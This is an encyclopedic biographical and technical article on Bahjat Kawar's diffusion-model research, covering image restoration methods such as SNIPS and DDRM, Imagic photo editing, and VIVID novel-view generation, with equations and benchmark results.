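# Bahjat Kawar: doctoral research on diffusion models at the Technion and work at Google and Apple

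## Kawar's career and the basics of diffusion models

Bahjat Kawar is a computer scientist who works on diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step with a trained neural network. Kawar received a PhD in 2023 from the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, and later joined Apple as a computer vision researcher. Kawar's papers, all co-authored, use these models to restore damaged images (DDRM), edit a photograph from a written instruction (Imagic) and generate a scene from a new viewpoint (VIVID). TIME changes the details an image generator fills in by default when a prompt doesn't specify them.

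### Education and posts

Kawar graduated from the Technion with a bachelor's degree in computer science, summa cum laude and as class valedictorian, and won its President's List award for excellence six times between 2017 and 2020. Kawar gives no date for the degree, but Michael Elad's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists August 2020 as the start of Kawar's graduate work, so the degree probably ended around then. Before the doctorate, Kawar also did a research internship at Cornell Tech in New York City and built websites and apps as a freelancer, but no dates are published for either.

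Elad, Kawar's doctoral supervisor, is a professor of computer science at the Technion who works on image processing. Much of Elad's earlier work concerns sparse representation, which describes an image as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Elad has also long been interested in recovering images from damaged or incomplete measurements, which became Kawar's subject too.

The sources disagree on the title of Kawar's PhD thesis. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses*, a list of graduates since 1988, lists it under 2023 as "Diffusion Models in Image Restoration". Elad dates the degree to August 2023 but gives the title as "Posterior Sampling via Langevin Dynamics". He also lists a master's degree for Kawar, finished in June 2022, with the same title. The university's list contains no such master's degree, and Kawar mentions none. The university is the better authority on the final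 title, and Elad's version may be a working title that he never updated.

On 23 February 2022, early in his doctorate, Kawar won the best paper award at the TCE-MLIS conference with Gregory Vaksman, another of Elad's doctoral students. Their paper presented SNIPS, a method for restoring degraded, noisy images. According to Technion's *Best Paper Award to Bahjat Kawar and Gregory Vaksman in TCE-MLIS Conference* (2022), SNIPS uses random sampling to reduce noise, sharpen images and increase their resolution. Kawar spent the following summer as a research intern at Google Research in Tel Aviv, where he worked on Imagic.

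In the winter semester of 2022/23, Kawar was the teaching assistant for Elad's new course on diffusion models. According to the course page, Technion's *Diffusion Diffusion Diffusion* (2022), the course was full by early September. After two or three lectures by Elad, each student presented a recent paper, implemented its algorithm and tried to extend it.

In *Image Denoising*, a long survey from the same period, Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023) traced the history of removing noise from pictures, a topic on which they counted nearly 30,000 papers. Around 2010, some researchers suspected that the field was finished because existing algorithms seemed close to the best achievable performance. Elad and colleagues argue that deep learning overturned this view, partly by producing better denoisers. Researchers also found that a good denoiser can guide the solution of other restoration problems, generate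 images from scratch, and produce many different sharp restorations of one damaged picture.

After the PhD, Kawar moved to Apple's office in Herzliya. Kawar's homepage lists no paper later than 2024, but *Accelerating Text-to-Video Generation with Calibrated Sparse Attention* (Yehezkel, Yadin et al., March 2026) gives Kawar's affiliation as Apple.

Kawar has worked with several collaborators more than once. Tomer Michaeli, of the Technion's electrical engineering department, works on image restoration and generative models and has supervised doctoral students jointly with Elad. One of them wrote the thesis *Image Restoration and Compression with Generative Models* (Ohayon, 2025). The *Bahjat Kawar* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two 2024 papers by Kawar, Michaeli, Elad and Noam Elata, one on training diffusion models from corrupted data and one on generation that a user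 can stop at any time. Elata later led the VIVID work as an intern at Apple. Hadas Orgad and Yonatan Belinkov wrote TIME with Kawar in 2023.

### Training a network to remove noise

All generative models learn from many examples how to turn random numbers into new samples that resemble those examples. In lecture slides, Elad (2025) places diffusion alongside other families, such as generative adversarial networks, and credits Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues with the first version. Oddly, the training task for diffusion involves no generation.

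The training program takes a clean image x and adds Gaussian noise z, an independent random number for each pixel drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It passes the noisy image y = x + z and σ to the network, which returns an estimate of the clean image, D(y, σ). The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and x. It repeats this over a large collection of images and noise levels that range from barely visible to overwhelming. In *Novel View Synthesis with Pixel-Space Diffusion Models*, Elata, Kawar and colleagues (2024) attribute the stability of diffusion training to the simplicity of this objective.

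A network that minimises squared error perfectly has a known form. It returns the conditional average E(x | y): the mean of all clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability. To compute such an average the network needs some grasp of which images are probable in the first place. Elad and colleagues make the point by leaving that knowledge out. If one looks only for the x that makes the observed y most likely, the answer is x = y, the noisy picture itself, and nothing has improved. Bayes' rule brings in the missing part:

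p(x | y) ∝ exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) · p(x)

The first factor favours images close to the measurement. The second, the prior p(x), favours images that look like real ones. Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but a trained denoiser contains a usable version of it, and a short formula extracts it:

∇ log p_σ(y) = (D(y, σ) − y) / σ²

Here p_σ is the probability density of images with noise level σ. The left side, called the score, is the direction in which a small change to y raises its probability fastest. The right side is the step from the noisy image to the denoised one, divided by the noise variance. So when the network removes noise, it moves the image in the direction of more probable images.

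To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. One might hope to run the network once and be done, but pure noise contains almost no information about any particular image, so the conditional average is close to the average of all images, a featureless smear. The program therefore moves only part of the way. From the current noisy image y at level σ it goes to a lower level σ′ by keeping the network's estimate and putting back a reduced share of the noise:

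y′ = D(y, σ) + (σ′/σ) · (y − D(y, σ))

If σ′ is nine tenths of σ, nine tenths of the estimated noise stays. The new image is slightly less random and gives the network slightly more information, so its next estimate is a little sharper. After enough rounds, the noise reaches zero and a clean image remains. Some versions swap part of the remaining noise for fresh noise at each step. Either way, a different random start leads to a different picture. Each round requires one run of the network, called a network evaluation, and researchers usually measure the computation these methods need by counting evaluations.

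### Many originals for one measurement

Restoration differs from free generation because a damaged picture already exists and the result has to agree with it. In a linear inverse problem every measured value is a weighted sum of the original pixel values, plus noise:

y = Hx + z

The matrix H describes how the image was damaged, and the person restoring the image knows H. If H leaves the image unchanged, the task is denoising, which Elad and colleagues call the simplest inverse problem. If H removes some pixels, the task is inpainting, which means filling in the missing pixels. If H mixes neighbouring pixels, the task is deblurring.

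When a noiseless camera averages each square of four pixels into one, H for a single square is the row (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If the measured value is 40, the original pixels could be any four values that add up to 160. They could all be 40, which makes a flat grey patch, or they could be 0 and 0 above 80 and 80, which makes a horizontal edge. The edge could also be reversed or vertical. If brightness takes whole values from 0 to 255, 708,561 originals fit this one measurement, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 16,384 such squares. Noise allows even more originals, since those that average 39 or 41 also become possible.

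The prior helps narrow down these candidates, which the measurement alone cannot distinguish. If neighboring squares show a roof line, for example, a horizontal edge is far more probable than random speckle. Usually, though, several plausible candidates remain.

Suppose two plausible originals remain, with equal probability: dark above bright (0, 0, 80, 80) and bright above dark (80, 80, 0, 0). A network trained on squared error returns their average, which is 40 everywhere. This is the flat grey patch that the prior has already ruled out, and such averaging is why restoration methods of this type tend to give blurred results. Its squared error is 1,600 per pixel whichever original is true. Posterior sampling draws one of the plausible originals at random, in proportion to its probability. It picks the wrong edge half the time, with an error of 6,400 per pixel, and otherwise makes no error,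 so its expected error is 3,200 per pixel, twice that of the average.

The factor of two in squared error holds in general because the true image and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, with the same spread around the mean. A perfect posterior sampler therefore scores about 3 decibels below the best possible average on PSNR, the standard measure of how close an image is to the true one, even though its pictures look real and the average does not. Unlike a single answer, repeated samples also show which details the measurement determines and which vary from draw to draw.

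A diffusion model suits this task because of how Bayes' rule behaves under logarithms:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The denoiser supplies the first term on the right and the known matrix H supplies the second. Only the second term changes with the type of damage, so in principle one trained network can be used for inpainting, deblurring and enlargement. SNIPS follows this combined direction in small steps and adds a little fresh noise each time, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. The second term is easy to compute for a clean image but hard for the half-noisy images in the intermediate steps, and DDRM offers one way to address this problem. *Taming Diffusion Models for Image Restoration* (Luo, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews work of this kind on tasks from denoising to haze removal.

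### How a prompt enters the model

A text-to-image model trains on images with captions, and the denoising network receives the caption as an extra input. Because the network cannot use words directly, a separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. This list of vectors is the text embedding. In commonly used encoders, each vector also depends on other words in the prompt, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

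The embedding reaches the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. At each position in the image, such a layer computes a vector called the query from the image features there. From each token's vector it computes two more, a key and a value, by multiplying with two matrices that the model learned in training. Yehezkel and colleagues give the standard formula, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a query or key:

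P = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), A = PV

The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of an image position and a token. The score is high when the position's query and the token's key point in similar directions. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output A at each position is the sum of the tokens' values, weighted accordingly.

With the prompt "a blue vase", a position in the middle of the picture might have scores, after the division by √d, of 0 for "a", 1 for "blue" and 2 for "vase". The softmax turns these into weights of about 9, 24 and 67 per cent. The layer's output at that position is then mostly the value of "vase", with a smaller share of "blue", and the network uses this output to estimate the clean image. A position in the background would have different scores and therefore a different mixture. Real models run several such calculations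 in parallel, each with its own matrices, and repeat them in many layers and at every denoising step.

The keys thus determine where in the picture a word has influence, and the values determine what it contributes there. Keys and values don't have to come from text. In VIVID, Elata and colleagues also take them from a photograph of the scene, so that the generated view can draw on details from the photograph.

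## Restoring damaged images with a diffusion model

By 2021 several research groups were restoring images with Langevin sampling, which takes many small, noisy steps. Most of their derivations assumed measurements with little or no noise. An earlier paper by Kawar, Vaksman and Elad allowed for strong noise, but only in denoising and inpainting. *SNIPS* (Kawar, Vaksman and Elad, 2021) extended the approach to any known linear degradation with Gaussian noise.

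### SNIPS and the coordinates of the damage

The measurement's term in Bayes' rule is hard to compute for a half-finished image because it involves two kinds of noise: the camera's noise in y and the noise that the sampler has added on purpose. When H also mixes pixels together, there is no workable formula. Kawar and colleagues undo the mixing with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as

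H = UΣVᵀ

U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without changing lengths. Σ is zero off its diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the singular values s. Multiplying an image by Vᵀ gives it new coordinates, and the damage multiplies each coordinate by its own s. If s is zero, the measurement contains no information about that coordinate.

For the camera that averages each square of four pixels into one, the new coordinates of a square are half the sum of its pixels and three half-differences: bottom row minus top row, right column minus left column, and one diagonal minus the other. The camera multiplies the half-sum by 0.5 and the half-differences by zero. If the top two pixels are 0 and the bottom two are 80, the half-sum and the bottom-minus-top coordinate are both 80, and the camera records 40. It would also record 40 for a flat grey patch with four pixels of 40, where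 the bottom-minus-top coordinate is 0, and for the reversed edge, where it is −80.

SNIPS treats the sampler's noise as built from the camera's noise instead of independent of it. While the sampler's noise in a coordinate is stronger than the camera's, the half-finished value amounts to the measurement plus extra noise, so the measurement alone determines the direction of the next step. Once the sampler's noise is weaker, the step combines the measurement with the denoiser's estimate. Where s is zero, the step uses only the denoiser's estimate. Because coordinates with different singular values converge at different speeds, SNIPS also gives each coordinate its own step size, an idea from Newton's method in optimisation.

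Kawar and colleagues tested SNIPS on small pictures of faces, bedrooms and towers. They drew eight restorations of each damaged image and compared the individual restorations with their average. In deblurring, single restorations had a PSNR of 25.54 and the averages 28.01, and the gap was around 2.4 decibels across the tests. In theory, a correct sampler should produce a gap of 2.5 decibels when eight samples are averaged and 3 decibels with unlimited samples, so the result is close to the expected value. When the researchers applied H to the restored images, the difference from the measurement also had almost exactly the strength of the camera noise.

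According to the paper, the SVD takes a lot of memory and computation, the method didn't yet work on images of general content, and it needs too many iterations. In one test of super-resolution, which enlarges a small image and fills in its detail, restoring eight faces took two minutes.

### How DDRM updates each coordinate

*Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models* (2022) introduced DDRM, a method Kawar developed with Elad, Stefano Ermon of Stanford University and Jiaming Song of NVIDIA. DDRM kept the SVD coordinates but replaced Langevin sampling with the much shorter schedule of a diffusion model.

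Each round starts as in ordinary generation, with the network estimating the clean image from the current one at noise level σ. The program converts this estimate to the SVD coordinates and draws a new value for each coordinate at a lower noise level σ′, using a bell curve whose centre and variance depend on how well the camera measured that coordinate. Let û be the network's estimate of the coordinate, v its current noisy value, and ȳ the measured value after division by s. This division also magnifies the measurement noise σ_y, so the noise in ȳ is τ = σ_y/s.

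If s is zero, there is no measurement and the program generates the coordinate:

centre û + √(1 − η²) · (σ′/σ) · (v − û), variance η²σ′²

This is the usual diffusion step, with some of the old noise replaced by fresh noise. The setting η, between 0 and 1, determines how much is replaced. The measurement still influences this step indirectly, because the network bases û on the whole image, including the coordinates that the camera recorded.

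If there is a measurement but it is noisier than the new level (τ > σ′), the program starts from the network's estimate and moves part of the way toward the measurement:

centre û + √(1 − η²) · (σ′/τ) · (ȳ − û), variance η²σ′²

If the measurement is at least as clean as the new level (τ ≤ σ′), a second setting, η_b, determines its share:

centre (1 − η_b)û + η_bȳ, variance σ′² − η_b²τ²

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the four-pixel camera has measurement noise of 0.05. The half-sum has a singular value of 0.5, so its effective noise τ is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The paper's experiments use η = 0.85 and η_b = 1. When the diffusion noise is 0.4, the measurement is less noisy, so the new value is centred on ȳ with variance 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. The measurement's own noise adds the other 0.01, which brings the total variance to 0.16.

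When the diffusion noise σ′ is 0.05, it is half the measurement's noise τ. The factor √(1 − 0.85²) is about 0.53, so the centre lies about 26% (0.53 × 0.5) of the way from the network's estimate to the measurement. If the estimate is 0.60 and the measurement is 0.70, the centre is about 0.63. When the diffusion noise drops to 0.01, the centre lies only 5% of the way to the measurement. The measurement therefore sets the coarse value early on, and the network removes the measurement's noise toward the end.

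In all three cases, the formulas keep the total noise in the coordinate at σ′, provided the network's estimate is right. The network therefore receives images with the same kind of noise it was trained on, whatever H is.

### Why an existing model works without retraining

Matching the noise allows the use of an ordinary denoising network, but a network trained for one particular H might still do better. One could train such a network by maximising the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-probability of the true image given the measurement. In Theorem 3.2, Kawar and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this training has the same objective as ordinary diffusion training.

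At each step, the bound compares two Gaussians for every coordinate, one based on the true image and the other on the network's estimate. They have equal variance, so the comparison reduces to the squared error of û times a weight, which normally depends on the singular value. With η = 1 and η_b = 2σ′²/(σ′² + τ²), every weight becomes 1/(2σ′²). The total is then a plain squared error, which is the same in SVD coordinates as in pixels because V preserves lengths. The bound therefore no longer depends on H and becomes the usual denoising objective.

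The theorem also assumes separate network weights for every noise level, but in practice one network handles them all. The paper's own settings don't meet the theorem's conditions either. In the example at noise 0.4, the theorem requires η_b ≈ 1.88, which would put the centre well past the measurement, on the opposite side from the network's estimate. With other settings the coordinates are weighted unequally, and the paper argues only that a pre-trained network is a good approximation to the best one.

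In a search over settings for noisy deblurring, η = 1 gave the least realistic images. Even where the theorem holds exactly, it concerns the training objective and does not prove that DDRM's outputs follow the true posterior distribution. The evidence for the method as people use it is therefore mainly experimental.

### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, one from each of its 1,000 classes. For 4× super-resolution, the researchers averaged each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one, leaving one value for every 16 in the original. For deblurring, they blurred each image with a uniform 9 by 9 square. For the noisy versions, they added noise of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

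They compared DDRM with SNIPS and two other methods that need no training for a specific type of damage. Regularization by Denoising (RED), which Elad had developed with Yaniv Romano and Peyman Milanfar, uses a denoiser inside an optimisation procedure. Deep Generative Prior (DGP) adjusts a generative adversarial network until its output fits the measurement. Each table cell gives PSNR (higher is better) and then KID (lower is better), a statistical distance between restored and real images, which the paper multiplies by 1,000.

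| Method | Network evaluations | Super-resolution, no noise | Super-resolution, noisy | Deblurring, no noise | Deblurring, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0 | 25.65 / 44.90 | 22.55 / 67.86 | 19.26 / 38.00 | 18.35 / 75.50 |
| DGP | 1,500 | 23.06 / 21.22 | 20.69 / 42.17 | 22.70 / 27.60 | 21.20 / 34.02 |
| RED | 100 (super-resolution), 500 (deblurring) | 26.08 / 53.55 | 22.90 / 43.45 | 26.16 / 21.21 | 14.69 / 121.82 |
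| SNIPS | 1,000 | 17.58 / 35.17 | 16.30 / 67.77 | 34.32 / 0.49 | 16.37 / 77.96 |
| DDRM | 20 | 26.55 / 7.22 | 25.21 / 12.43 | 35.64 / 0.71 | 25.45 / 15.24 |

The baseline is bicubic enlargement for super-resolution and the untouched blurry image for deblurring. In noiseless super-resolution, DDRM's PSNR is less than one decibel above the baseline, but its KID is about one sixth of the baseline's, so the gain is mostly in realism. Each evaluation takes about 0.09 seconds on the researchers' graphics card, so DDRM needs about two seconds per image and SNIPS about a minute and a half.

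DDRM does not score best in every comparison. SNIPS has a better KID in noiseless deblurring, though it needs 50 times as much computation. In noiseless super-resolution, RED scores 0.73 on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, slightly above plain DDRM's 0.72. The paper's text mentions only the first of these exceptions. A version of DDRM that also receives the correct ImageNet class reaches 0.74, but RED does not have that information.

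Noiseless deblurring is also a relatively easy task. DDRM scores 35.64, while just applying the pseudo-inverse of the blur, a matrix that reverses the blur as far as possible, scores 32.41. This method fails on noisy images because it amplifies the noise along with the picture.

DDRM's advantage is largest in the noisy tests, but the setup was somewhat unfavorable to the competing methods. The researchers kept the settings from the noiseless tests for all three, arguing that a general method shouldn't need tuning for each problem. They also ran SNIPS with one evaluation per noise level instead of the three used in the original work. They report that RED still performed worse than DDRM after retuning.

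In a larger test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, DDRM with 20 evaluations reached a PSNR of 24.29 and a KID of 13.18 in noisy super-resolution. With 100 evaluations, PSNR rose to 24.70 but KID worsened to 15.25, so more computation doesn't reliably improve the result.

DDRM also needs less memory than SNIPS. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so the full matrix V would have about 39 billion entries. For common types of damage, DDRM does not need to store this matrix. Block averaging, for instance, treats every block alike, so one small decomposition works for the whole picture.

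### JPEG files and later solvers

DDRM requires a linear H that the user knows, along with the noise level. JPEG compression breaks the first condition, because it converts blocks of 8 by 8 pixels into frequencies and rounds them, and rounding is not linear. Kawar, Ermon and colleagues (2022), in *JPEG Artifact Correction using Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models*, found a way around this with the same four authors. In the noiseless case, DDRM needs H only to damage an image and the pseudo-inverse only to map a measurement back to an image. JPEG encoding and decoding can play these two parts, since encoding a decoded file again gives the same file. At each step the program corrects the network's estimate x̂ as follows:

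x′ = x̂ − Decode(Encode(x̂)) + Decode(y)

This step replaces the part of the estimate that JPEG would have kept with what the actual file contains. The network still supplies the details that compression destroyed. The program gets the compression strength from the rounding table stored in the file.

The researchers compared this general method with QGAC, a network trained specifically for JPEG files at quality settings from 10 to 100. The two performed about equally at quality 10, where a single restoration had a PSNR of 27.68 against 28.01 for QGAC. Averaging eight restorations raised the PSNR to 28.37 but took eight times as much computation. At quality 5, which is outside QGAC's training range, even a single restoration did better, at 25.19 against 23.85. *DriftRec* (2022) presents a diffusion method for JPEG files that needs no information about the compression, but its training requires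 pairs of clean and compressed images.

Later solvers have mostly tried to remove the need for an SVD. Every matrix has one, but computing and storing it can be impractical when H lacks convenient structure. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems*, identify this as a limitation of DDRM and two later methods, DDNM and ΠGDM, and give medical tomography as an example. They object to the limited range of problems DDRM can handle, not the quality of its restorations.

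An alternative called DPS works directly with pixels. At each step it treats the network's estimate as the true clean image, computes how badly H times this estimate fits the measurement, and moves the noisy image to improve the fit. To find the direction, it differentiates through the whole network, which takes time and memory. Li and Wang avoid both this differentiation and the SVD by solving a smaller optimisation problem at each step, and they report a notable speed-up over DPS and ΠGDM. By 2025, DDRM was no longer the most general solver of its type. Its 20-step updates still suit damage with a simple structure, such as block averaging or missing pixels.

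### Training on damaged data and stopping early

DDRM requires a network already trained on clean images. In medicine such images can be scarce because a full magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is slow and expensive, so hospitals often record only part of the data. In *GSURE-Based Diffusion Model Training with Corrupted Data*, Kawar, Elata, Michaeli and Elad (2023) trained diffusion models without any clean images.

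The method builds on a formula by the statistician Charles Stein, which gives the average error of a denoiser f without reference to the clean image x. For a noisy image y with n pixels and noise level σ,

E‖f(y) − x‖² = E‖f(y) − y‖² + 2σ² E[∇·f(y)] − nσ²

The first term on the right measures how much the denoiser changes the image. The second contains the divergence ∇·f, which measures how strongly each output pixel depends on the corresponding input pixel, so this term penalises a denoiser that copies the noise. If f leaves the image unchanged, the first term is zero and the divergence is n, so the formula gives nσ², the error of the untouched noisy image.

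A generalised version, GSURE, handles missing data by measuring the error only in the SVD coordinates that survived. Different training images must lose different coordinates, so that each coordinate survives in some images. The training objective gives more weight to coordinates that rarely survive. Kawar and colleagues prove that this objective equals the usual one if the network's error is statistically independent of which coordinates are missing. In their trained networks, this condition held approximately for about half of the noise levels.

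For the main test, they divided small greyscale pictures of faces into patches, erased each patch with a probability of 20% and added slight noise. They measured the results with FID, another measure of statistical distance from real images, in which lower is better. After training on the damaged pictures, the GSURE model reached an FID of 8.82 with 100 generation steps. The same network reached 6.84 after training on clean pictures, and 123.08 after ordinary training on the damaged ones. When the researchers erased 60% of the patches and added more noise, the GSURE model's FID rose to 28.31. They also trained a model on knee MRI scans with simulated gaps, and it removed noise about as well as one trained on complete scans. Because all the damage was simulated, they call for tests on real data before any clinical use.

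A second paper by the same four people, *Nested Diffusion Processes for Anytime Image Generation* (Elata, Kawar and colleagues, 2023), presents a way to stop a diffusion model early and still get a sharp image. If a user stops an ordinary model early, the best available picture is the network's current estimate, which is a blurred average. The nested method replaces this estimate with the result of a complete short diffusion run. An outer process takes a few large steps, and at each step an inner process generates a finished image. The outer process then adds noise to this image and continues from there. The method works with existing models without further training.

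With 5 outer steps of 50 evaluations each, Nested Diffusion had an FID of 3.57 on ImageNet when stopped after the first 50 evaluations, while ordinary sampling stopped at the same point had 284.13. After all 250 evaluations, ordinary sampling was slightly better, with 2.16 against 2.28. The comparison at 50 evaluations overstates the advantage of Nested Diffusion, because a user who knows the time limit can plan a shorter ordinary run. An ordinary run planned for 100 evaluations reached 2.44, compared with 3.08 for Nested Diffusion after 100 of its 250. Nested Diffusion therefore helps users who don't know in advance when they will stop, for example because they want to look at previews and discard the poor ones.

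Elata and colleagues also used DDRM as the inner process. When they filled in half of an image's pixels, PSNR rose from 31.20 after 10 evaluations to 35.07 after 30, almost the same as plain DDRM's 35.08. In colourisation, the final result was clearly worse than plain DDRM's, at 21.55 against 23.92.

### Robust classifiers

With Elad and Roy Ganz, another Technion researcher, Kawar also applied diffusion models to image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on pictures altered in this way. In classifiers trained like this, the changes that would most raise the score for "cat" also make a picture look more like a cat to people. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022, published at the ICML conference in 2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested whether classifiers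 with this property are also harder to fool. They derived such changes from a diffusion model and trained a classifier to match them, without training it on any attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 55.39%, compared with 60.82% for adversarial training, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.61% to 78.56%.

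## Research at Google and Apple: editing photographs and generating new views

An edited photograph has to agree with the original except where the user wants a change, whereas a restored image has to agree with a measurement. In editing, no known matrix H separates the parts to change from the parts to keep. During his Google internship, Kawar worked on this problem with Shiran Zada, who contributed equally, and other colleagues. Their paper, *Imagic* (2022), appeared at the CVPR conference in 2023.

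The method, also called Imagic, takes one photograph and a short text describing the desired result. Earlier text-based editors made only certain kinds of edits, such as adding an object or changing the style, or needed extra input, such as a mask over the area to change or several photographs of the same subject. Kawar, Zada and colleagues wanted to make non-rigid edits, which change the pose or shape of something in the picture. They present Imagic as the first method to make complex edits of this kind to a single real photograph.

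### How Imagic makes a standing dog sit

Given a photograph of a standing dog and the text "a sitting dog", Imagic produces an image of the same dog sitting in the same place. An image generator given only the text would draw a different dog in a different place. Imagic preserves the dog and its surroundings in three steps.

In the first step, the text encoder turns the text into an embedding, e_tgt, and the program looks for a nearby embedding that fits the photograph. It adds noise ε to the photograph x and measures how well the network f_θ, with weights θ, estimates that noise from the noisy version x_t:

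L(x, e, θ) = E‖ε − f_θ(x_t, t, e)‖²

E is the average over random noise and noise levels t. Ordinary diffusion training uses an equivalent formula, since subtracting the noise from an image gives the clean image. But here the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the embedding for 100 steps. With the resulting embedding, e_opt, the model generates pictures roughly like the photograph, with a similar dog in a similar place.

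The program doesn't ask the user to describe the original, for example as "a standing dog", because it can't blend embeddings of different lengths. Most of the experiments used Google's text-to-image model Imagen, whose embeddings vary in length with the number of tokens. Blending also works well only between embeddings that lie close together, which is why the search is short. After only 10 steps, though, e_opt is still so close to e_tgt that the next stage ties both to the photograph, and the dog stays standing. After 1,000 steps, the results look no better than after 100, and sometimes worse.

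In the second step, the program keeps e_opt fixed and fine-tunes the weights on the photograph for 1,500 steps, with the same objective. The model then reproduces this particular dog instead of a similar one. Imagen first generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it with two more diffusion models. The researchers also fine-tune the first of these two enlarging models, to preserve the photograph's fine details in the enlarged picture. Without fine-tuning, the model didn't fully reproduce the photograph even before any edit, and it lost the photograph's details as the edit grew stronger.

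The third step blends the two embeddings and generates the edited picture from the result:

ē = η·e_tgt + (1 − η)·e_opt

If an entry in the embedding is 0.2 for e_tgt and 0.5 for e_opt, the blended entry at η = 0.7 is 0.29. The model reproduces the photograph at η = 0 and receives only the target text at η = 1.

The researchers usually chose a value between 0.6 and 0.8. They measured how well the output fitted the text and how close it stayed to the photograph on 150 pairs of images and texts. Below 0.4, the output was almost identical to the photograph, because fine-tuning affects the model's output around e_opt as well as at that point. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the output began to change and to fit the text better.

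These are averages, and the best value depends on the photograph, the edit and the random start. When the researchers edited a photograph of a dog to make it jump, the jump first appeared at η = 0.8 with one random start and at 0.7 with another. With a third, as η increased, the dog turned its head the other way before it jumped. The two automatic measures were too imprecise to choose η for a given photograph, so a person has to choose it.

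### Cost, user study and failures

With Imagen, the optimisation takes about 8 minutes per photograph on two TPUv4 chips, Google's processors for machine learning. A version built on the public model Stable Diffusion takes 7 minutes on one A100 graphics card. Editing the same photograph with a different text requires a new optimisation, because it starts from the embedding of the target text.

The pictures in the paper show Imagic at its best. For each edit, the researchers generated results from 8 random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise, and picked the best one. For a fairer test, they assembled TEdBench, a set of 100 photographs, each with a text that asks for a complex non-rigid edit. On this set they compared Imagic with three methods:

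- SDEdit adds noise to the photograph and removes it again under the new text.
- DDIB turns the photograph into noise with the help of a text describing it, then generates a new picture from that noise with the target text.
- Text2LIVE generates a new layer and places it over the original.

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a photograph, a text and two edited versions in random order, one of them always from Imagic, and chose the better version. Each participant judged 20 images, one of which appeared twice, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who chose differently the second time. This left 9,213 answers, of which 3,030 compared Imagic with SDEdit, 3,131 with DDIB and 3,052 with Text2LIVE. Participants preferred Imagic more than 70% of the time in each comparison.

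The study used a single fixed seed for every method that involves chance, so the preference doesn't come from picking the best of eight results. The researchers did choose η by hand, though they also tuned SDEdit and DDIB. The choice of edits probably mattered more. *Imagic* acknowledges that the other methods weren't designed for complex non-rigid edits, which are what TEdBench consists of. The result is therefore good evidence for changes of pose and composition but weak evidence for simpler changes of colour or style. It also doesn't show how often an edit succeeded, because people only chose the better of two attempts.

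Imagic fails in two main ways. Sometimes the edit is too weak or doesn't appear at all. A higher η usually helps, but in a few cases it destroys much of the original picture with every seed the researchers tried. In other cases the edit works, but the zoom or camera angle changes too. This is hard to avoid because the camera usually shifts at a lower η than the edit needs. Imagic also inherits the weaknesses of the underlying generator, such as Imagen's poor rendering of human faces.

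The researchers warn that people could use such tools to make fake images that mislead viewers, and they call for more research on detecting edited and generated pictures. They expect Imagic to reproduce its generator's social biases, but less than generating images from text alone does, because most of the content comes from the photograph.

### Image editing without training on each photograph

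By 2026, developers of leading image editors trained one model in advance to follow editing instructions on any picture, so users no longer had to wait through several minutes of training per photograph. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) compared 29 editing models on 2,388 tasks. Unlike Imagic, none of them involves fine-tuning on the photograph being edited. A multimodal language model graded the results using detailed scoring rules. Overall scores for English instructions ranged from 1.19 for InstructPix2Pix, an instruction-following model from 2023, to 3.99 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. The best model with public weights, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, scored 2.69.

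The group of tasks most similar to making a dog sit covers actions, movements and facial expressions. Nano Banana Pro scored 4.54 on these tasks for following the instruction and 4.58 for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, compared with 3.81 and 3.93 for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Models now do worse on edits that require reasoning, such as marking the shortest path in a diagram. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored only 1.26 for following instructions on these edits.

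Per-image fine-tuning thus seems to have disappeared from general-purpose editing, though it may still have specialised uses. Kawar, Zada and colleagues had already said that slow optimisation was an obstacle to using Imagic in products. Imagic's fine-tuned weights also work for only one photograph and one text, whereas TIME, Kawar's next project on text-to-image models, changes a model in a way that affects all the images it generates later.

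### VIVID: a new view from one photograph

At Apple, Kawar moved from editing the contents of a scene to generating views of it from new camera positions. VIVID (View Inference Via Image Diffusion) dates from November 2024 and appeared at CVPR in 2025. Elata, then an Apple intern, wrote the paper with Kawar, Yaron Ostrovsky-Berman, Miriam Farber and Ron Sokolovsky of Apple. Apple released the code. Kawar's only other known paper from Apple is the 2026 work by Yehezkel, Yadin and colleagues on faster video generation.

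VIVID takes one photograph and a description of a camera movement, and generates the view from the camera's new position. Older methods estimate the distance to every point in the photograph, shift the pixels accordingly and fill in the gaps, so errors in the estimated distances distort the result. VIVID performs the whole task with one diffusion model. Because a single photograph doesn't show what is behind a sofa or outside the frame, the model generates one of many plausible views, much as a restoration method generates one of many plausible originals.

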